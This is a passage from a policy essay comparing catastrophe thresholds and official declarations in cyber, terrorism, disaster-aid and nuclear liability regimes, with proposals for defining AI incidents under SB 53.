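Malicious software can hit thousands of unconnected companies in different countries, so location is little help in deciding which losses belong together. Definitions of a cyber event can group losses by shared technology instead. In Kovrr's *Cyber Catastrophes Explained*, a cyber catastrophe starts with a disruption at a service provider or in a technology and spreads by repeating that disruption wherever possible. A hospital in Ohio and a factory in Japan could belong to the same event if they ran the same software. The definition also does not require identifying the attacker. Kovrr, which models cyber risk, estimates that such an event typically takes one to six months, and suggests basing an hours clause on that estimate.

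Cyber insurance has no standard wording yet for what counts as one event. Gallagher's *The Risk of a Cyber Catastrophe* describes clauses written by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, and the policies insurers sell to their own customers increasingly differ. CyberCube estimates that the strictest of those policy wordings could cut the American insurance industry's loss from a 1-in-100-year cyber catastrophe by up to 65 percent, as reported in Insurance Insider US's *Stringent event wordings could reduce 1-in-100-year US cyber loss by 55%-65%*.

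*Addressing catastrophic cyber risk*, from the insurer Beazley, describes a 50 percent sub-limit, a lower cap on policy payments, for two kinds of catastrophic event: a cloud outage of more than 72 hours, and malware that spreads through an operating system and seriously harms the functioning of a state. Here 72 hours is the minimum length of the outage, whereas in a windstorm clause it is the longest period over which an insurer can add up losses.

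### One AI model and 30 small attacks

SB 53 refers to "a single incident" but has no time window and no test for when separate attacks share a cause. Suppose a criminal group uses one AI model to attack a different hospital's computers every six days for six months. Each of the 30 attacks kills or seriously injures three patients, for a total of 90.

| Event definition | People counted together | More than 50? |
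|---|---|---|
| 72-hour window | 3 | no |
| 168-hour window | 6 | no |
| 504-hour window | 12 | no |
| English unities test | probably 3, since the dates and places differ | probably not |
| WilProp's "series of similar causes" | 90 | yes |
| Kovrr's cyber definition with a six-month window | 90, if the attacks spread one disruption through shared technology | yes |

The window in an hours clause is too short for AI law, but the clause's structure would work with a longer window and a clear cause test. A statute could add together harms within six months, the period in DORA's recurring-incident rule, if they came from one group's plan or from the same fault in a model. Use of the same model should not be enough, because unrelated crimes by different users would then count together. Any six-month period should count, because a developer allowed to choose the window would pick one that kept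 it below the threshold, whereas an insurer picks the hours that help it exceed a retention. The law could also date each injury from the attack that caused it, as the COVID rulings dated each nursery's loss from its closure, so that a patient who died weeks later would still count.

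## Certification and loss layers in US terrorism insurance

Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the federal government shares insurers' losses from an attack only if the Treasury Secretary certifies the attack, which means formally finding that it meets the conditions in the statute. Certification requires more than $5 million in insured losses. The government pays only if losses also exceed a separate, much higher threshold.

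Congress created the program in November 2002, after the attacks of September 11 led most insurers to stop covering terrorism. GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020) cites an industry figure of nearly $16 billion in building projects that were stalled or abandoned because developers could not get the coverage their lenders required. The law therefore requires insurers to offer terrorism coverage in most kinds of commercial property and casualty insurance, on the same terms as coverage for other losses. Businesses can decline it. The government shares the risk with insurers and charges them nothing in advance.

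### From an attack to a federal payment

To certify an act, the Secretary must find that it was violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, and that it did damage in the United States or to certain aircraft, ships or diplomatic premises abroad. One or more people must also have committed it as part of an effort to coerce the population or the government. Blowing up a bank to rob it would not meet this last condition, however much damage it did. Until 2007 the program also excluded domestic terrorism.

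The Secretary can't certify an act that caused $5 million or less in property and casualty insurance losses. The statute, as reprinted in the House Financial Services Committee's *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), requires the Secretary to consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, and forbids delegating the decision. The decision to certify or not is final, and no court may review it.

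Certification releases no money by itself. The rest of the calculation works like this:

1. Insured losses from certified acts must exceed $200 million across the industry in a calendar year. This compensation threshold is the program trigger.
2. Each insurer bears a retention, which the statute calls a deductible, equal to 20 percent of the premiums it earned in the eligible lines in the previous year.
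3. The government reimburses 80 percent of the insurer's losses above its retention.
4. Once the year's insured losses reach $100 billion, neither the government nor the insurers pay for the excess, except that an insurer still has to pay up to its own retention.
5. In later years, Treasury recovers some or all of the federal money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies.

The certification threshold applies to losses from a single act, while the trigger applies to total losses over a year. Fifty unconnected bombings that each caused $4.5 million of insured losses would cost insurers $225 million, which is more than the trigger, but the government would pay nothing because none of the bombings could be certified.

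Suppose an insurer that earned $5 billion in eligible premiums last year loses $3 billion in a certified attack, and no other insurer has any losses.

retention = 0.20 × $5 billion = $1 billion

federal payment = 0.80 × ($3 billion − $1 billion) = $1.6 billion

insurer's cost = $3 billion − $1.6 billion = $1.4 billion

Treasury then has to recover more than it paid. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) gives the rule, which amounts to

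surcharges = 1.4 × (R − U)

where U is the part of the losses that the government did not reimburse. R is the industry's total insured losses or an industry-wide retention, whichever is lower. That retention was about $53.3 billion for 2025. Here R is $3 billion and U is $1.4 billion, so policyholders pay $2.24 billion and Treasury ends up $640 million ahead. The surcharge applies to commercial policies generally, although Treasury can vary it by region and type of insurance, so a bakery in Nebraska could help pay for an attack in New York.

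If the insurers' own share exceeded $53.3 billion after a very large attack, Treasury would not have to recover anything, though it could choose to, with a surcharge of up to 3 percent. The federal money therefore works like a loan with a 40 percent markup after a moderate attack, and taxpayers risk a lasting cost only after a catastrophic one. The markup probably helps explain why the House bill extending the program is estimated to reduce the federal deficit by more than $1 billion (Congressional Record, 2026).

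### How Congress shifted the cost to insurers

Congress has made the terms less generous several times. The table applies different versions of them to the same $3 billion loss, before any recovery from policyholders.

| Terms | Program trigger | Retention | Federal share | Insurer bears | Treasury pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | none | 7 percent | 90 percent | $615 million | $2.385 billion |
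| 2014 | $100 million | 20 percent | 85 percent | $1.3 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Since 2020 | $200 million | 20 percent | 80 percent | $1.4 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Amendment that failed in 2026 | $250 million | 20 percent | 70 percent | $1.6 billion | $1.4 billion |

For a large insurer, most of the shift came from the higher retention, which reached 20 percent in 2007. The program trigger makes no difference in this example because the loss is 15 times the trigger, though the trigger has attracted more attention. Congress introduced a trigger of $50 million in 2006, doubled it to $100 million in 2007, and raised it to $200 million in yearly steps between 2015 and 2020.

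The trigger can leave a small insurer without federal payment even when its losses far exceed its retention. Suppose a regional insurer with $50 million in premiums loses $150 million in an attack, and other insurers lose $30 million. Its retention is only $10 million, but it receives no federal payment because the industry total of $180 million is below the trigger. If the other insurers had lost $51 million, the total would have been $201 million and the regional insurer would have received $112 million. GAO notes the same danger for captives, which are insurance companies that businesses set up to insure themselves.

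Representative John Rose proposed the amendment in the last row of the table, which would also have required a study of charging insurers an annual fee. The House Financial Services Committee rejected it 49 to 2. Supporters of a higher trigger can argue that private insurers should carry more of the risk after more than 20 years of the program. But it is doubtful that a higher trigger would save taxpayers money on attacks near the current one, because Treasury must recover 140 percent of what it pays for them. The Congressional Research Service warns that if Congress keeps moving costs to insurers, the program could eventually share little of the risk.

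Some of the program's dollar amounts rise without new legislation. An insurer's retention rises with its premiums, and the industry-wide retention rose from about $41 billion for 2020 to $53.3 billion for 2025. Congress set the $5 million certification threshold and the $100 billion cap in 2002 and has never changed them.

No one has applied these layers to a real loss, because no Treasury Secretary has certified an act of terrorism. The program is still useful because its main purpose is to keep insurers selling terrorism cover, and between 60 and nearly 80 percent of eligible businesses buy it, depending on the measure.

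### The Boston Marathon bombing

On April 15, 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. Although most people would call the bombing terrorism, the Treasury Department never certified it as such or said publicly whether it was considering doing so or why it had not.

Treasury reviewed the attack internally. GAO reports that insured losses in the eligible lines came to $2.1 million, according to Massachusetts insurance officials, so the Secretary had no power to certify it. The figure was low partly because the program excludes health and life insurance, which would have covered much of the cost of the casualties. If at least 48 of the injured were seriously hurt, the bombing exceeded SB 53's casualty figure of 50 while causing less than half the loss needed for certification. A scheme with no minimum loss can avoid this result.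 Australia has such a scheme, and a minister declared the Bondi Beach attack of December 2025 a terrorist incident under it.

Insurers did not know the total losses at the time. Some could not tell whether the bombing had failed the monetary test or the test of the attackers' intent, which Treasury could have clarified in one sentence.

Certification would not have brought any federal money either, since the program trigger in 2013 was $100 million, about 48 times the reported losses. Certification still mattered because many private insurance policies define terrorism as an act the Treasury Secretary has certified. Whether a damaged shop or restaurant could collect might therefore depend on the Secretary's decision and the type of policy.

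| Policy | Attack certified | Attack not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial policy with terrorism cover | insurer pays | insurer would normally pay, as for another explosion |
| Ordinary commercial policy, terrorism cover declined | insurer can refuse | insurer may have to pay, if the exclusion covers only certified acts |
| Stand-alone policy for certified acts | insurer pays | insurer does not pay |
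| Stand-alone policy for terrorism whether certified or not | insurer pays | insurer pays |

Without certification, insurers could not rely on exclusions limited to certified acts, but they also did not have to pay claims under stand-alone policies with the same limit. A restaurant that had declined terrorism cover could therefore be paid, while a neighbor that had bought one of those stand-alone policies could not. Insurers' own reinsurance could also depend on certification, since some reinsurance contracts use the same definition. Workers' compensation was largely unaffected, because state laws generally don't allow insurers to exclude terrorism from it.

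### GAO's findings on Treasury's silence

All five insurers GAO interviewed for its 2020 review wanted better communication from Treasury after an event like the Boston bombing. Four of them, and other industry stakeholders, said that without it they might not know whether to pay claims. If an insurer waits, it may miss a state deadline for paying claims or breach its own policies. If it pays early and the Secretary then certifies the attack, it may have paid a business that had declined terrorism cover. Treasury responded that state regulators can extend the deadlines. Five insurers is a small sample, but the problem follows from the wording of the policies.

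In 2015, Congress told Treasury to study a reasonable timeline for certification, and seven of the nine commenters asked for a deadline. Treasury refused to set one because the facts of attacks vary too much, and promised better public communication instead. Its 2016 rule requires a public notice within 30 days after the Secretary begins a review, but Treasury treats the earlier internal review as a separate phase that requires no notice. The Boston Marathon bombing inquiry never got past that phase, so Treasury could handle a similar attack today without any public notice.

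GAO also found that Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security understood Homeland Security's role in the process differently, and that Treasury had no written agreements with either department it must consult. GAO recommended that Treasury make such agreements and announce when it is considering an event for review, and Treasury agreed.

Britain's terrorism insurance program also depends on an official finding, but the British Treasury has 21 days to make one after the program's administrator formally requests it. The limit was 10 days until 2015, when officials extended it to give the police enough time to establish whether an attack was terrorism.

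### The 2026 bills

The program expires at the end of 2027, and both chambers of Congress have passed bills to extend it to 2034. The House bill would also change the certification threshold. Representative Mike Flood introduced it in January 2026 with a threshold of $25 million, and six days later offered an amendment reducing the threshold to $10 million, starting in 2029. The committee approved the amended bill 51 to 2. The full House passed a slightly different version on June 29 by 373 to 15, as Carrier Management reported.

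The House Financial Services Committee wrote that the higher threshold would ensure that the program "applies only to truly noteworthy events". On the House floor, Flood said that the increase would keep the threshold in line with inflation. Flood's reason fits the number much better, because the original $5 million is worth about $9.2 million in 2026 prices and would be worth about $10 million in 2029 at 3 percent annual inflation. The first proposal, $25 million, went far beyond inflation. The bill does not index the new figure, which would have to rise to about $11.6 million by 2034 to keep its value.

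The change would hardly affect federal spending, although Flood also said that it would protect taxpayers. Insured losses of $8 million are far below the $200 million program trigger, so an attack of that size could lead to a federal payment only if other certified attacks in the same year brought the total above the trigger. Even then, the government would pay at most $6.4 million of those losses, before subtracting any insurer's retention. The change would matter more to private policyholders. After an $8 million attack, a business with a stand-alone policy for certified acts could collect under the present threshold but not under the new one. A business that had declined terrorism cover might be able to collect only under the new threshold.

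The House bill would also give Treasury 90 days after publishing notice of a review to certify an act. Any act it had not certified by then would become ineligible. The committee's version allowed no extension. The House added one at Treasury's request, according to APPA, an association of public power utilities. If the Secretary lacked enough information, the review could continue until 365 days after the damage.

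Some extra time is reasonable because a motive can be much harder to establish than a $5 million loss. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the FBI investigated his motive for more than a year and found no single clear one. Under the House bill, such an attack would become ineligible even if evidence of a political motive appeared after the deadline.

The bigger weakness is that the 90 days begin only when Treasury publishes a notice. Treasury must do so within 30 days of "beginning the process of determining whether to certify", but the bill does not say whether an internal review counts as part of that process. If Treasury keeps its present view that an internal review doesn't count, an attack like the one in Boston would lead to no notice and no deadline. Treasury would also not have to explain itself, because the bill requires an explanation only for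 acts that Treasury has publicly put under review. Starting the 90 days on the day of the attack would fix this problem.

The Senate's much simpler bill, as introduced in April, extends the program and postpones the dates for recovering federal money (U.S. Senate, 2026, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026*). It keeps the $5 million threshold and sets no deadline for certification. The Senate passed its bill by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). As of the next day, the two chambers still differed on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*), so they have to agree on one text before the House's $10 million threshold can become law.

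### Separate thresholds for AI incidents

AI law has no equivalent of the program's two thresholds, one for deciding whether an event qualifies and another for deciding whether public money is available. SB 53 does not require any official to find that AI caused an incident. A statute could require such a finding at a low level of harm, such as one death or a few million dollars of damage, and set a much higher threshold for any payment. This would be useful if Congress created a federal backstop for AI insurance. The test of intent would have to change, because an AI agent can do great damage without anyone trying to coerce a government. The low threshold should also count deaths and injuries, so that an incident like the Boston bombing does not fall below it because little property was damaged. Insurers would probably use the official finding in their own policies and exclusions, so the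 official should have to publish refusals as well as certifications, by a deadline that runs from the date of the harm. Barring courts from reviewing the decision is defensible when businesses need their claims paid quickly, but a developer that faces penalties because of the finding should be able to appeal.

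## Declarations left to a political office-holder

The US Treasury Secretary can refuse to certify a terrorist attack, but cannot certify one that cost insurers $5 million or less. Some other office-holders are not bound by a minimum loss. The US president can refuse disaster aid to a state whose damage is twice FEMA's indicator, or grant it to a state whose damage is half the indicator. Australia's Treasurer can declare a terrorist incident even if it cost insurers nothing.

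### From a governor's request to the president's decision

An American disaster declaration normally takes five steps:

1. The governor asks for a damage assessment. FEMA and state officials then list the affected counties and estimate the public cost per resident.
2. The governor requests a declaration, within 30 days of the event under eCFR's *Requests for major disaster declarations*.
3. FEMA's regional office summarizes the damage and makes a recommendation, which goes through headquarters to the president.
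4. The president grants or refuses the request, with no deadline and no duty to give reasons.
5. After a refusal, the governor has 30 days to appeal. eCFR's *Appeals* allows one appeal, and it goes back to the president.

The president can also skip the damage assessment after an obvious catastrophe. This is the best argument for discretion, because a state with a flooded capital shouldn't have to assess the damage before it gets help.

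Under the Stafford Act, the test is whether an effective response is beyond the capabilities of the state and its local governments. The act requires aid to be impartial but, CEPR complains, gives the president no criteria for deciding who gets it. *It's three times harder for blue states to get disaster funding* (Frank, 2026) reports that a state cannot sue over a refusal, because the act excludes liability for discretionary decisions.

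In practice, FEMA's indicator worked almost like a rule for years. A former FEMA chief of staff told Frank that the agency followed it about 100 percent of the time when recommending for or against Public Assistance. From 2007 until April 2025, presidents approved every request for Public Assistance in which FEMA found damage above the threshold. A president could end this practice without changing any law.

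### Research on swing states and disaster aid

*The Political Economy of FEMA Disaster Payments* (Garrett and Sobel 2002; journal version 2003) contains the best-known finding on the politics of disaster aid, that politics explains nearly half of the aid. This finding does not concern the president's decisions.

Garrett and Sobel studied all 50 states from 1991 to 1999. They first compared the number of declarations each state received with its importance to the president's reelection:

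importance = electoral votes × [1 − 4 × (X − 0.5)²]

Garrett and Sobel scored each state's electoral importance by its number of electoral votes and how evenly the parties had split its presidential elections since 1956. A state with 20 electoral votes scores 20 if the split is even, but 12.8 if Democrats have won 80 percent of the elections. After controlling for the number of catastrophes that insurers recorded, Garrett and Sobel found that states with higher scores received more disaster declarations. The rate of declarations was highest in 1996, when Bill Clinton was running for reelection. Having a governor from the president's party made no difference.

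The "nearly half" comes from their second comparison, of how much money states received. For each House member a state had on a subcommittee overseeing FEMA, it received about $31 million more than its insurance claims and Red Cross aid would predict. Together, these extra amounts came to 44.5 percent of all relief. The Cato Institute quotes the figure in a discussion of whether presidents' aid decisions are political, although the figure is based on House subcommittee membership.

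The committee effect may also have been temporary. *The Political Economy of FEMA* examined the years between FEMA's move into the Department of Homeland Security and Hurricane Katrina, and found that states with members on the oversight committees no longer received more money, but states that mattered to the president still received more declarations.

*Political Disaster* (Reeves, 2011) focuses on the president and covers 1981 to 2004. It measures a state's competitiveness by the losing party's average share of the state's vote in the last three presidential elections. From 1989 on, a highly competitive state could expect 0.87 declarations a year and an uncompetitive one 0.43, after controlling for damage. Before 1989, competitiveness had no significant effect. Reeves attributes the change partly to the Stafford Act, which widened the president's discretion in November 1988. But Ronald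 Reagan left office two months later, so the effect of the new law can't be separated from that of the new president.

The doubling is a statistical model's estimate of the difference between states with high and low competitiveness. In the raw figures for the whole period, the more competitive half of states averaged 0.84 declarations a year, about a quarter more than the other half's 0.68. The study also counts declarations, not the share of requests approved, so governors in swing states may simply have asked more often. Its measure of damage is also flawed because it relies partly on PCS's list of insurance catastrophes, and PCS raised its threshold in 1997, in the middle of the period.

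Need still matters more than politics. In Harvard Magazine's *The Politics of Disaster*, Reeves called actual need the best predictor of a declaration, "bar none", and said that politics becomes a question in marginal cases, such as a 1994 freeze in Michigan for which the state received less than $6 million in aid. An earlier study by Sylves and Búzás found that a state's partisanship had no significant effect on approvals between 1953 and 2003, though Reeves points out that the study had no objective measure of damage.

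### Bias in medium-sized disasters

Later studies measure the physical event directly, which largely answers the objection that politically important states might just have worse weather. In *Disastrous Discretion*, Schneider and Kunze (2025) examined every hurricane that struck the United States from 1965 to 2018. They found no political bias after very strong or very weak hurricanes, but after medium ones, areas governed by the president's party received up to twice as many declarations. This bias accounts for 8.3 percent of relief spending, or about $400 million a year. That is much less than the earlier study's 44.5 percent, although the two studies measure different kinds of influence.

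Refusals follow a similar pattern. *Make it Burn* (2024) summarizes research by Gasper, which found that presidents are less likely to refuse a request as the damage rises. In election years, they refuse requests from closely contested states only at lower levels of damage.

FEMA's own assessments may not be neutral either. *Bureaucracy and Political Bias* (Farkas and Kim, 2025) compares the agency's damage reports for 133 flood disasters with a hydrological model's estimates of water flow. The paper totals the value of housing in areas where the estimated flow exceeded that of a flood expected every 18 months. After an average flood, a county one standard deviation less favorable to the president was 4 percentage points less likely to be on FEMA's list of places needing aid. The bias disappeared in the worst floods and was significantly smaller when a career civil servant, rather than a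 political appointee, oversaw the assessment.

The sample includes only disasters that a president eventually declared, so it can't show whether FEMA's assessments influenced refusals. It does show that a threshold based on measured damage is only as impartial as the people who measure it. Leaving a few counties out of the assessment could put a medium-sized flood below the indicator, but would hardly matter after a catastrophic one.

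### What voters do after a refusal

Presidents have a reason to approve doubtful requests, because voters notice their decisions. Gasper and Reeves (*Make It Rain?*, 2011) compared county election results from 1970 to 2006 with storm damage and disaster declarations in the six months before each vote.

| President's decision | Effect on president's vote | Effect on governor's vote |
|---|---|---|
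| Grants the request | up 0.5 points | up 4.0 points |
| Refuses the request | down 0.9 points | up 2.7 points |

Governors gain politically from requesting a disaster declaration even if the president refuses, which encourages weak requests. The president also gains by approving these requests, while federal taxpayers across the country share the cost. This explains why earlier administrations were accused more often of being generous to swing states than of denying aid to states that opposed them.

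A president who considers only votes has little to gain from approving aid in counties where their support is already low. Gasper and Reeves found no electoral reward for a declaration in the quarter of counties that had given the president the least support at the previous election.

### Refusals since April 2025

On April 11, 2025, President Trump refused Washington State's request for help after storms in November 2024. FEMA had documented $34 million of damage, more than twice the state's threshold of $14.5 million. By March 2026 Trump had refused nine requests for Public Assistance that met FEMA's threshold, according to Frank, who reviewed 2,500 disaster declarations for E&E News. Six of the nine requests came from states with a Democratic governor and two Democratic senators, two from politically mixed states, and one from Nebraska, where Republicans hold all three offices.

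In July, the Associated Press published a separate analysis, *Trump approves 80% of GOP disaster aid — and 60% for Democrats* (Lieb and Wildeman, 2026). The two analyses sort the states differently.

| Analysis of Trump's second term | States | Share of requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| E&E News, March 2026 | Democratic governor and two Democratic senators | 23 percent |
| E&E News, March 2026 | Republican governor and two Republican senators | 89 percent |
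| AP, July 2026 | Democratic governor | about 60 percent |
| AP, July 2026 | Republican governor | 80 percent |
| AP, July 2026 | voted against Trump in 2024 | less than half |
| AP, July 2026 | voted for Trump in 2024 | more than three-quarters |

The gap is much smaller when AP sorts states by the governor's party alone, probably because some states that voted for Trump have Democratic governors. Kansas and North Carolina are two such states, and both received aid. How a state voted seems to matter more than its governor's party.

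The 23 percent approval rate for Democratic-led states rests on few cases. Frank counts ten refusals, which implies about three approvals in 13 decisions. But if those states' requests were as likely to be approved as requests from Republican-led states, a rate this low would almost never occur by chance. In Trump's first term, the rates were 93 percent for Democratic-led states and 89 percent for Republican-led ones, so the gap is new to his second term.

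Waiting times have also grown. Lieb and Wildeman found that approvals now take a month and a half on average, compared with about three weeks in Trump's first term and under Joe Biden, and less than two weeks under the four presidents before them. Democratic-led states waited 80 days on average for an answer, while Republican-led states waited 39.

White House spokesperson Abigail Jackson said there was "no politicization" in these decisions. She said Trump reviews requests more thoroughly than any earlier administration did and no longer rubber-stamps FEMA's recommendations. Rumbach's *A New Politics of Federal Disaster Declarations?* also raises a less partisan explanation, that the administration may have made declarations harder for everyone to get so that states pay for more of their own disasters. MaryAnn Tierney, a former senior FEMA official, likewise sees a policy of declaring fewer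 disasters.

A higher bar would explain why there are more refusals, but it would explain the gap between the parties only if Democratic-led states had been asking for help with much smaller disasters, relative to their thresholds. That looks unlikely, since FEMA had documented high damage in eight of the ten cases Trump refused. Trump has also boasted of past election victories in states when announcing aid to them, which makes the official explanation harder to believe.

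One comparison in the E&E analysis is weaker than it looks, because the administration could have adopted a stricter policy between the decisions being compared. Trump approved aid for Oklahoma, where damage was less than $40,000 above the threshold, on March 18, 2025, before the first refusal of a request that met the threshold. Settling the question would require comparing damage with the threshold for every request since April 2025, approved or refused.

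The administration has not published any new criteria. When it refuses a request, it usually says only that the damage was not beyond the state's capabilities. In June 2026, 17 senators wrote to the White House budget office to ask for FEMA's recommendations and any new metrics (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2026).

The refusals to Democratic-led states cost them about $250 million in 14 months, less than 1 percent of what Public Assistance pays over such a period. As in the hurricane and flood studies, politics seems to matter most in medium-sized disasters, where a threshold would otherwise decide the outcome. The money still matters to the places that lose it. According to Frank, the affected counties in Democratic-led states had voted overwhelmingly for Trump.

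### Australia's declarations for Bondi and Perth

In Australia, a minister has discretion to declare a terrorist incident. The declaration stops terrorism exclusions in eligible commercial policies from having effect, so insurers must handle claims for property damage, business interruption and public liability under the policies' other terms. Insurers can recover some of the cost from a public reinsurer, the Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation (ARPC), which has a $10 billion government guarantee.

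The law sets no minimum loss. After consulting the Minister for Home Affairs, the minister has to be satisfied that a terrorist act has happened in Australia.

Two days after the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney on December 14, 2025, Treasurer Jim Chalmers signed Australian Treasury's *Terrorism and Cyclone Insurance (Declared Terrorist Incident—Bondi Beach) Declaration 2025* (2025). Its two-sentence operative part identifies the attack by place and date and contains no estimate of losses. Australian Treasury's *Commonwealth overrules exclusion clauses for Bondi attack insurance claims* (2025) explained that no affected business should have a legitimate claim denied because of a terrorism exclusion. Affected businesses therefore knew within two days that such an exclusion would not block a claim, whereas some American businesses never got an answer after the Boston bombing.

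The declaration also came with a "reduction percentage", which reduces what insurers owe if losses threaten to exceed the scheme's resources. At 20 percent, a business with an eligible loss of $1 million would receive $800,000, before any policy excess. The percentage for Bondi was zero, according to ARPC's *Bondi Beach attack declared a terrorism incident* (2025). The amount of damage therefore affects how much insurers pay, but not whether the attack counts as terrorism.

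The second case shows that an attack can be declared even when no insured losses are expected, because the law sets no minimum loss. On January 26, 2026, someone tried to bomb a crowd at an Invasion Day rally in central Perth. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors brought the first terrorism charge in Western Australia's history, according to SBS's *Alleged Invasion Day rally attacker ‘self-radicalised’, WA Police say, declaring terror act*. Assistant Treasurer Daniel Mulino signed the insurance declaration on March 18, 51 days after the attack. ARPC said in *Perth CBD incident on 26 January 2026 declared* (2026) that it knew of no property damage and expected no insured losses.

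Declaring an incident with no known losses costs almost nothing and protects any business that later turns out to have a claim. It also bases the label "terrorism" on what the attacker tried to do, even if the bomb failed to go off.

Both declarations went in favor of policyholders, so they don't show how the system handles a refusal. The law sets no deadline for the minister's decision, and the two declarations took two days and 51 days. The delay in Perth probably did no harm because nobody was waiting for money. A declaration is a public legal document that goes before Parliament, but a decision not to make one may leave Parliament with nothing to examine.

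### Britain's tribunal and three European pools

In Britain, insurers can dispute a refusal to certify an attack as terrorism. Pool Re, the reinsurer that British insurers set up with government backing in 1993, pays only if the Treasury certifies the attack or, when the Treasury refuses, if a tribunal finds that it was terrorism. The Treasury must also decide within 21 days, so it can't settle the matter by not deciding.

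A tribunal needs a legal test to apply, and Britain's is fairly narrow. The attackers must have acted on behalf of, or in connection with, an organization that tries to overthrow or influence a government by force. This could exclude a lone attacker with no such connection. The Australian and American tests don't require an organization.

Certification also can't extend insurance to losses it doesn't cover. After the London Bridge attack of June 2017, police closed nearby Borough Market for 11 days. Many traders lost income but had no physical damage, which Pool Re's cover for lost income required. Parliament changed the law in 2019 so that Pool Re could cover such losses.

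France, Germany and Spain mostly do without a political declaration for terrorism:

- French law makes insurers include terrorism in property policies and borrows its definition from the criminal code. Ministers do have to issue an order before the separate scheme for natural catastrophes pays.
- In Germany, the specialist insurer Extremus sells terrorism cover for large commercial properties, with a federal guarantee behind it. The policy wording determines whether an attack qualifies.
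- Spain's public insurer, the Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros, covers terrorism along with floods and earthquakes, and pays without an official declaration. It is not liable, however, if the government classifies an event as a national catastrophe or calamity.

In all three countries, insurers or courts can still disagree about an attacker's motive, but a claimant can argue the point under a written definition without waiting for a minister's declaration. Under Spain's exception, a government declaration takes cover away, which is the opposite of its effect in Australia.

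### Numbers and discretion compared

These regimes and the earlier ones suggest how each arrangement performs.

| Arrangement | Speed | Predictability | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number alone, such as one death under Seveso III | as fast as someone can establish the facts | high | people dispute or shade the count |
| Discretion alone, as in Australia | two days to several weeks | depends on the minister | a minister favors some claimants, or never decides |
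| Number that only advises, as in US disaster aid | slower, since a decision follows the count | high only while presidents follow the number | a president refuses eligible states |
| Number as a minimum, as in US terrorism insurance | no deadline at present | low above the minimum | an official leaves a qualifying event uncertified |

An office-holder with discretion can decide very quickly, but nothing requires it. Decisions under the same American law took less than two weeks under several presidents and now take more than three times as long. A numeric threshold is more predictable, but it excludes a failed bombing and can't allow for a disaster that overwhelms one small county.

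AI law could combine a numeric threshold and an official's discretion differently, by letting the official add cases but not remove them. If an incident killed or seriously injured more than 50 people and met SB 53's other conditions, the legal consequences would follow automatically. Below that figure, an official could still declare an incident serious, with written reasons, for instance if an AI system had nearly caused a mass poisoning. The automatic rule would prevent a government from sparing a developer it relied on for defense work. The government could still single out a developer that had criticized it, so the developer should be able to appeal to a court. Career staff should count the victims and publish the count, since political appointees may distort it. An official could make a provisional finding within two days, as Australia did after Bondi, and confirm or withdraw it within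 90 days. If the official refused or did nothing by then, victims and insurers should be able to take the case to an independent tribunal, as insurers can in Britain. An appeal to the person who refused, which is all an American governor gets, would not be enough.

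## The extraordinary nuclear occurrence test

Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for American nuclear accidents, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can declare an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Victims who sue then do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The NRC can make this declaration only if the accident meets two numeric tests, one for how much radiation left the site and one for how much damage it did. It has never done so, even for the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

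### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Congress passed the act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power by capping what operators could owe. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes the present layers:

1. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance for harm outside the site.
2. If claims exceed that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor.
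3. If claims may exceed both layers, the owners can owe a surcharge of 5 percent on the second.

The total, as calculated by the Congressional Research Service (2025), is

$500 million + 95 × $158.0 million = $15.5 billion

or $16.3 billion with the surcharge. The industry's liability stops there, and Congress has committed itself only to decide whether more relief is needed. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a household near a plant depends on this fund. The act now runs until the end of 2065.

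A victim still has to win or settle a claim to get any of the money. If a valve fails and radioactive iodine drifts over a dairy farm, the farmer might normally have to prove from the operator's own records that the operator maintained the valve carelessly. After a finding of an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, the farmer only has to prove that the release contaminated the milk and what the milk was worth.

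The operator and its insurers agree to this in advance, through waivers in their insurance and indemnity contracts. They also give up the argument that the victim contributed to the injury, and victims get more time to sue. The defendants can still dispute the injury, its cause and the amount of damages.

### The release test

The criteria are in Part 140 of the NRC's regulations, under the heading eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*. An accident can pass the release test through either dose or contamination. The dose route requires that at least one person outside the site received, could have received or might receive more than one of these amounts:

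| Part of the body | Dose |
|---|---|
| Whole body | 20 rem |
| Bone marrow | 20 rem |
| Thyroid | 30 rem |
| Other organs or tissues | 30 rem |
| Skin | 60 rem |

A rem is a unit of radiation dose that allows for biological effect. Nuclear workers may normally receive up to 5 rem a year, so the whole-body threshold equals four years at that limit. The calculation includes both radiation from outside the body and radioactive material in air, water and food.

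The contamination route requires a total of at least 100 square meters of off-site property, less than half a tennis court, with readings above one of these levels:

| Type of radiation | Adjoining land that the operator owns or leases | Other off-site property |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, from elements heavier than uranium | 3.5 microcuries per square meter | 0.35 microcuries per square meter |
| Alpha, from other elements | 35 microcuries per square meter | 3.5 microcuries per square meter |
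| Beta or gamma, measured at 1 centimeter | 40 millirads per hour | 4 millirads per hour |

These are levels above natural background, at least eight hours after the material lands. For a spill during transport, the levels in the right-hand column apply and there is no minimum area.

The regulation also defines an event as "one or more related happenings", which is looser than SB 53's "single incident" because several linked releases can count together.

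### The damage test

An accident that passes the release test must also meet one of these conditions:

- Five or more people outside the site die or go to hospital within 30 days, with objective clinical evidence of injury from the nuclear material.
- One person suffers at least $2.5 million of off-site damage, or everyone together suffers at least $5 million.
- At least 50 people each suffer $5,000 or more of off-site damage, and the total damage is at least $1 million.

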